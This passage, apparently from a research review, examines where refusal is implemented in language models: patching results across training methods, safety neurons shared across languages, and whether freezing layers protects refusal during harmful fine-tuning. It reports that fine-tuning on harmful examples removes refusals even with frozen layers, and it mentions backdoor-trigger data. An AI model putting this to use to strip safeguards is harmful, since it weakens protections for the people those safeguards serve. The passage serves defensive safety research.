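$L$ is the amount by which the likeliest refusal word outscores the likeliest compliant word. A $\Delta$ of 1 means the model now responds as it would to the harmless prompt, and 0 means the patch had no effect. The researchers then took the five layers with the largest effects and used a gradient-based estimate to choose five attention heads. They patched those heads and the layers' feed-forward blocks one at a time. A negative score for a head or block means it normally works against refusal.

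The table lists the component with the largest effect in each of the nine trained models. The number in brackets is the average correlation between the original ranking of components and the rankings from resampled prompt pairs, where 1 means an identical order.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | attention head, layer 30 (0.75) | feed-forward, layer 31 (0.81) | feed-forward, layer 29 (0.63) |
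| Gemma-2-9B | feed-forward, layer 40 (0.45) | feed-forward, layer 39 (0.93) | feed-forward, layer 38 (0.39) |
| Qwen3-8B | feed-forward, layer 32 (0.79) | feed-forward, layer 31 (0.90) | feed-forward, layer 32 (0.87) |

Only Qwen had the same top component, the layer-32 block, under two methods. That block promoted refusal, whereas the top block after reasoning-augmented training, in layer 31, suppressed it. In Gemma, all the patched components had similar effects after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, between 0.24 and 0.47, so which one ranked first means little. After reasoning-augmented training, Gemma's effects were much more uneven, and the layer-39 block stood out with a score of −0.44.

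In all nine models, patching whole layers had its largest effect late in the network. But a late peak is likely wherever a model computes refusal, because later layers leave less computation between the copied vector and the answer. After the last layer, copying the vector at the final token copies the prediction itself. The researchers patched individual heads and blocks only in the five layers with the largest effects, so they could not have found an important component much earlier.

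The differences between methods could also have other causes. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the researchers used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, compared with 20,000 for the other methods. The trained models also refused at different rates. On one benchmark, Gemma gave unsafe answers to 31% of harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning and to none after ORPO. The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so they can't say how much the top component would vary between two runs of one method. Chen and colleagues found almost the same neurons with five seeds, but their training could only rescale feed-forward neurons.

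Refusal directions varied less than the components. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning-augmented training. In Gemma's late layers, their cosine similarity was still 0.72 to 0.8. Many components can write to the same direction, so two models could produce similar directions with different heads and blocks.

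The steering results are another reason not to assume that patching shows where refusal happens. Steering the reasoning-trained Gemma towards refusal at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest reduced unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests from 36% to 17%. The same steering at the layers with the largest patching effects reduced them only from 38% to 33%.

### Safety neurons in different languages

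The safety neurons that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues identified for different languages typically overlapped by less than 30%, which they took as a sign that each language has its own. Two other studies report a set of safety neurons shared across languages.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked only at attention modules, where they count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. For each language, they measured how much switching off each neuron changed the model's output, on average, across 802 harmful requests, and kept the top 3% in each layer. They then removed any neurons also in the top 3% for ordinary requests. The two lists overlapped by more than 90%, so less than 0.3% of the neurons remained. They call the neurons that a language has in common with English its shared safety neurons.

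Zhang and colleagues then disabled these neurons in two models and counted harmful answers on two multilingual benchmarks, AdvBench-x and MultiJail. The table shows the rise in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Each language's full set | Only neurons shared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 25.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 36.8 | 6.3 |
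| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 36.0 | 5.7 |

Disabling random neurons never raised harmful answers by more than three points, so both the full sets and the shared neurons matter. The paper calls their effects comparable, but disabling the shared neurons produced only 16–37% of the rise that disabling the full sets did. This comparison is approximate because only the full-set averages include English. Still, most of the effect seems to depend on neurons outside the shared set, which fits Zhao and colleagues' account better than the paper's summary suggests.

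Zhang and colleagues also trained only the English safety neurons, using refusals translated into several languages. In Llama, harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 31% to 2%. Training the same number of random neurons lowered them to 13%, which achieved 63% of that reduction. Training random neurons gave a similar or larger share of the reduction in Llama on AdvBench-x and in Gemma-2-9B on both benchmarks, but only 4% of it in Qwen on MultiJail. Training the safety neurons worked better in every case, but in Llama and Gemma most of the benefit came from training on multilingual refusals, regardless of which neurons were trained.

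Training also reduced harmful answers in languages it left out. Without any Bengali examples, harmful answers to Bengali requests fell from 66% to 13% on one benchmark and from 73% to 15% on the other. Refusal training can therefore transfer between languages, but without a control using randomly chosen neurons, we can't tell whether the transfer depends on the neurons selected. The number of shared neurons also grew during training, so even this set was not fixed.

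Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, found that training a model on harmful answers in one language also weakened its refusals in others. To find the weights involved, they scored each weight by multiplying its change by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers in a given language, then kept the top 20%. In a version of Qwen2-7B trained on English, the English set shared 62–91% of its weights with the sets for four other languages, but only 36% with a set for ordinary instructions.

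These percentages can't be compared directly with Zhao and colleagues' figure of less than 30%, because larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain 20% of a model's weights share 20% of their members on average, while two random sets of 0.5% share only 0.5%. For sets as small as Zhao and colleagues', an overlap of 10% would be 20 times the overlap expected by chance. Poppi and colleagues' method also makes overlap more likely, because the change in each weight is the same whichever language supplies the gradient. The same is true of their set for ordinary instructions, so the gap between 36% and 62–91% is still evidence of something shared. But this evidence concerns the weights through which harmful training acts, which may differ from those that normally produce refusals.

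### Harm that the model detects but does not refuse

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested at which stage refusal fails in languages with less training text, something that counting shared neurons doesn't show. It used 385 harmful requests and matched harmless versions in 18 languages, sorted into four groups by the amount of training text available. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of translated harmful requests in the group with the most training text and over 70% in the two groups with the least.

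They then trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the residual stream. They measured success as the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was at least 0.85 in all but the least-supported group of languages, so the models carried information about harm in languages such as Hindi and Swahili even where they often failed to refuse. In those cases, activity along the refusal direction calculated from English prompts was often too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers were close to guessing in late layers.

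These results are consistent with a refusal mechanism that is shared across several languages but activated to different degrees in each. Such a mechanism would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found that refusals tended to be more reliable in languages that shared more neurons with English. But Ifebi and colleagues studied the activity of whole layers, so their results don't identify any neurons. Their classifiers may also have used information that the model doesn't use, and they counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, even if the model misunderstood the request.

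### Does freezing the components preserve refusal?

Fine-tuning a model on another task often weakens its refusals. If one set of components produced refusals and the rest of the model could not override them, a developer could prevent this by freezing those components' weights while training the rest.

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the safety weights they had found in the chat version of Llama-2-7B would preserve its refusals when it was fine-tuned on harmless instructions. After ten examples, the model failed to refuse 53% of harmful requests with no weights frozen and 23% with 67% of the weights frozen. After 100 examples, the same freeze reduced failures only from 94% to 89%, and freezing less than half of the weights made no difference.

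Two studies published in 2025 were more encouraging. Li, Yao and colleagues froze their safety layers and largely preserved refusal. Zhao and colleagues first used examples of refusals to train the safety neurons that ordinary text doesn't need, then trained the whole model on mathematics problems with nothing frozen. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that Li, Yao and colleagues' evaluation used ordinary instructions and data containing a hidden trigger, not openly harmful examples.

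| Study | Protection | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | up to 67% of weights frozen | 10–100 ordinary instructions | little benefit beyond 10 examples |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | 5–9 consecutive layers frozen, or 16–33% of all layers | ordinary instructions, or data with a hidden trigger | refusal largely preserved |
| Zhao and colleagues | selected neurons strengthened beforehand | mathematics problems | harmful answers 26% instead of 41% (Llama-2), 41% instead of 79% (Mistral) |

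The last result doesn't conflict with Wei and colleagues', because strengthening refusals in advance is a different intervention from freezing. Even with strengthened refusals, Llama-2 gave a good number of harmful answers after the mathematics training, having given none before it.

The other two results are harder to reconcile, because both studies used ordinary instructions and Wei and colleagues froze more of the model. The arrangement of the frozen weights may partly explain the difference. Wei and colleagues froze the same share of weights in every row. Even their largest freeze left nearly a third of each row free to change, so training could still alter every output of every matrix. Freezing whole layers prevents any change to the calculations inside them. The amount and type of further training may also matter.

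### A harder test in 2026

Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing more rigorously in October 2026. They trained six chat models on harmful examples until they almost stopped refusing, then ran each original model and its damaged version on the same text. They copied the original's whole residual stream into the damaged model for every token, one layer at a time. Copying at an early layer restored few refusals, but copying beyond a certain depth restored most of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, that depth was layer 15 or 17, depending on the set of runs.

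Lee and colleagues tried to protect refusals by freezing every layer up to that depth, which in Llama was more than half the model, and repeating the training. With 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate still fell from at least 91% to 4% or less in every model. They also froze the layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had identified in four other models. Refusal rates there fell to between 0% and 19%, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in each model worked about as well.

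With fewer harmful examples, freezing these layers preserved refusals almost completely in two models and partly in two others, and worked better than freezing an equal number of layers at the other end of the network. In Llama, the protection held with ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. It also held when 5% of a mixed training set of 100 examples was harmful, with refusal rates of 74–92%, but at 15% the refusal rate fell to 8–14%. Freezing these layers could therefore help a developer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples.

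The models also kept some caution after the larger dose of training. Across the six models with frozen layers, an automated judge rated 30% of answers as safe even though they contained no recognised refusal phrase, compared with 7% after the same training with no layers frozen. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. Liu, Li and Wu saw a similar change when they zeroed 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network hardly reduced the unsafe answers, so the effect depended on which layers were frozen.

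### Can other components take over?

Wei and colleagues suggested that further training might create alternative pathways around the frozen weights. Lee and colleagues looked for these pathways by repeating the copying experiment on models they had trained with frozen layers. When they froze layers 0 to 5 of Llama, the depth at which copying restored refusals stayed at layer 15. When they froze layers 0 to 17, that depth moved to layer 27 or 28.

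The depth had to move up somewhat, because the frozen layers are identical in the original and the retrained model and copying from one to the other at those layers changes nothing. It could have stopped just above layer 17, but it moved about ten layers further. In the other five models, it ended up two to nine layers above the frozen ones.

Training can evidently undo refusal by changing only the early layers or, in most of the models Lee and colleagues tested, only the late ones. When they let only the first four layers change, refusals fell to 32% or less in all six models. When they let only the last one or two layers change, refusals fell to 13% or less in four of the models, but the two OLMo-2 models kept between 33% and 96% of theirs.

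Poppi and colleagues found something similar for individual weights. They froze the weights that their search had linked to safety in every language, trained the model on harmful answers again and repeated the search. The second search had to find different weights, because frozen weights don't change and so always score zero. The changes to either set alone were enough to weaken refusals. In Qwen2, the original set's changes raised harmful answers to English requests from 0% to 32%, and the new set's changes raised them to 31%.

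Both studies show that other components could learn to prevent refusals, but neither shows that other components took over refusing. The frozen layers may have worked exactly as before while later layers learned to override them. Lee and colleagues' classifiers support part of this account. After the model was trained on harmful examples, a classifier built on the original model could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones with a success rate of 0.75 to 0.995. But that ability seems to come mostly from pretraining, since models without safety training scored 0.91 to 0.94. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of OLMo-3 at different stages of training suggested the same.

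A failed freeze therefore shows that protecting the frozen components isn't enough, but those components may still be the ones that normally produce refusals. Better evidence that other components can take over refusal comes from studies such as *No Single Neuron of Failure*, in which Xie, Shi and colleagues trained models to refuse without their most important refusal neurons.
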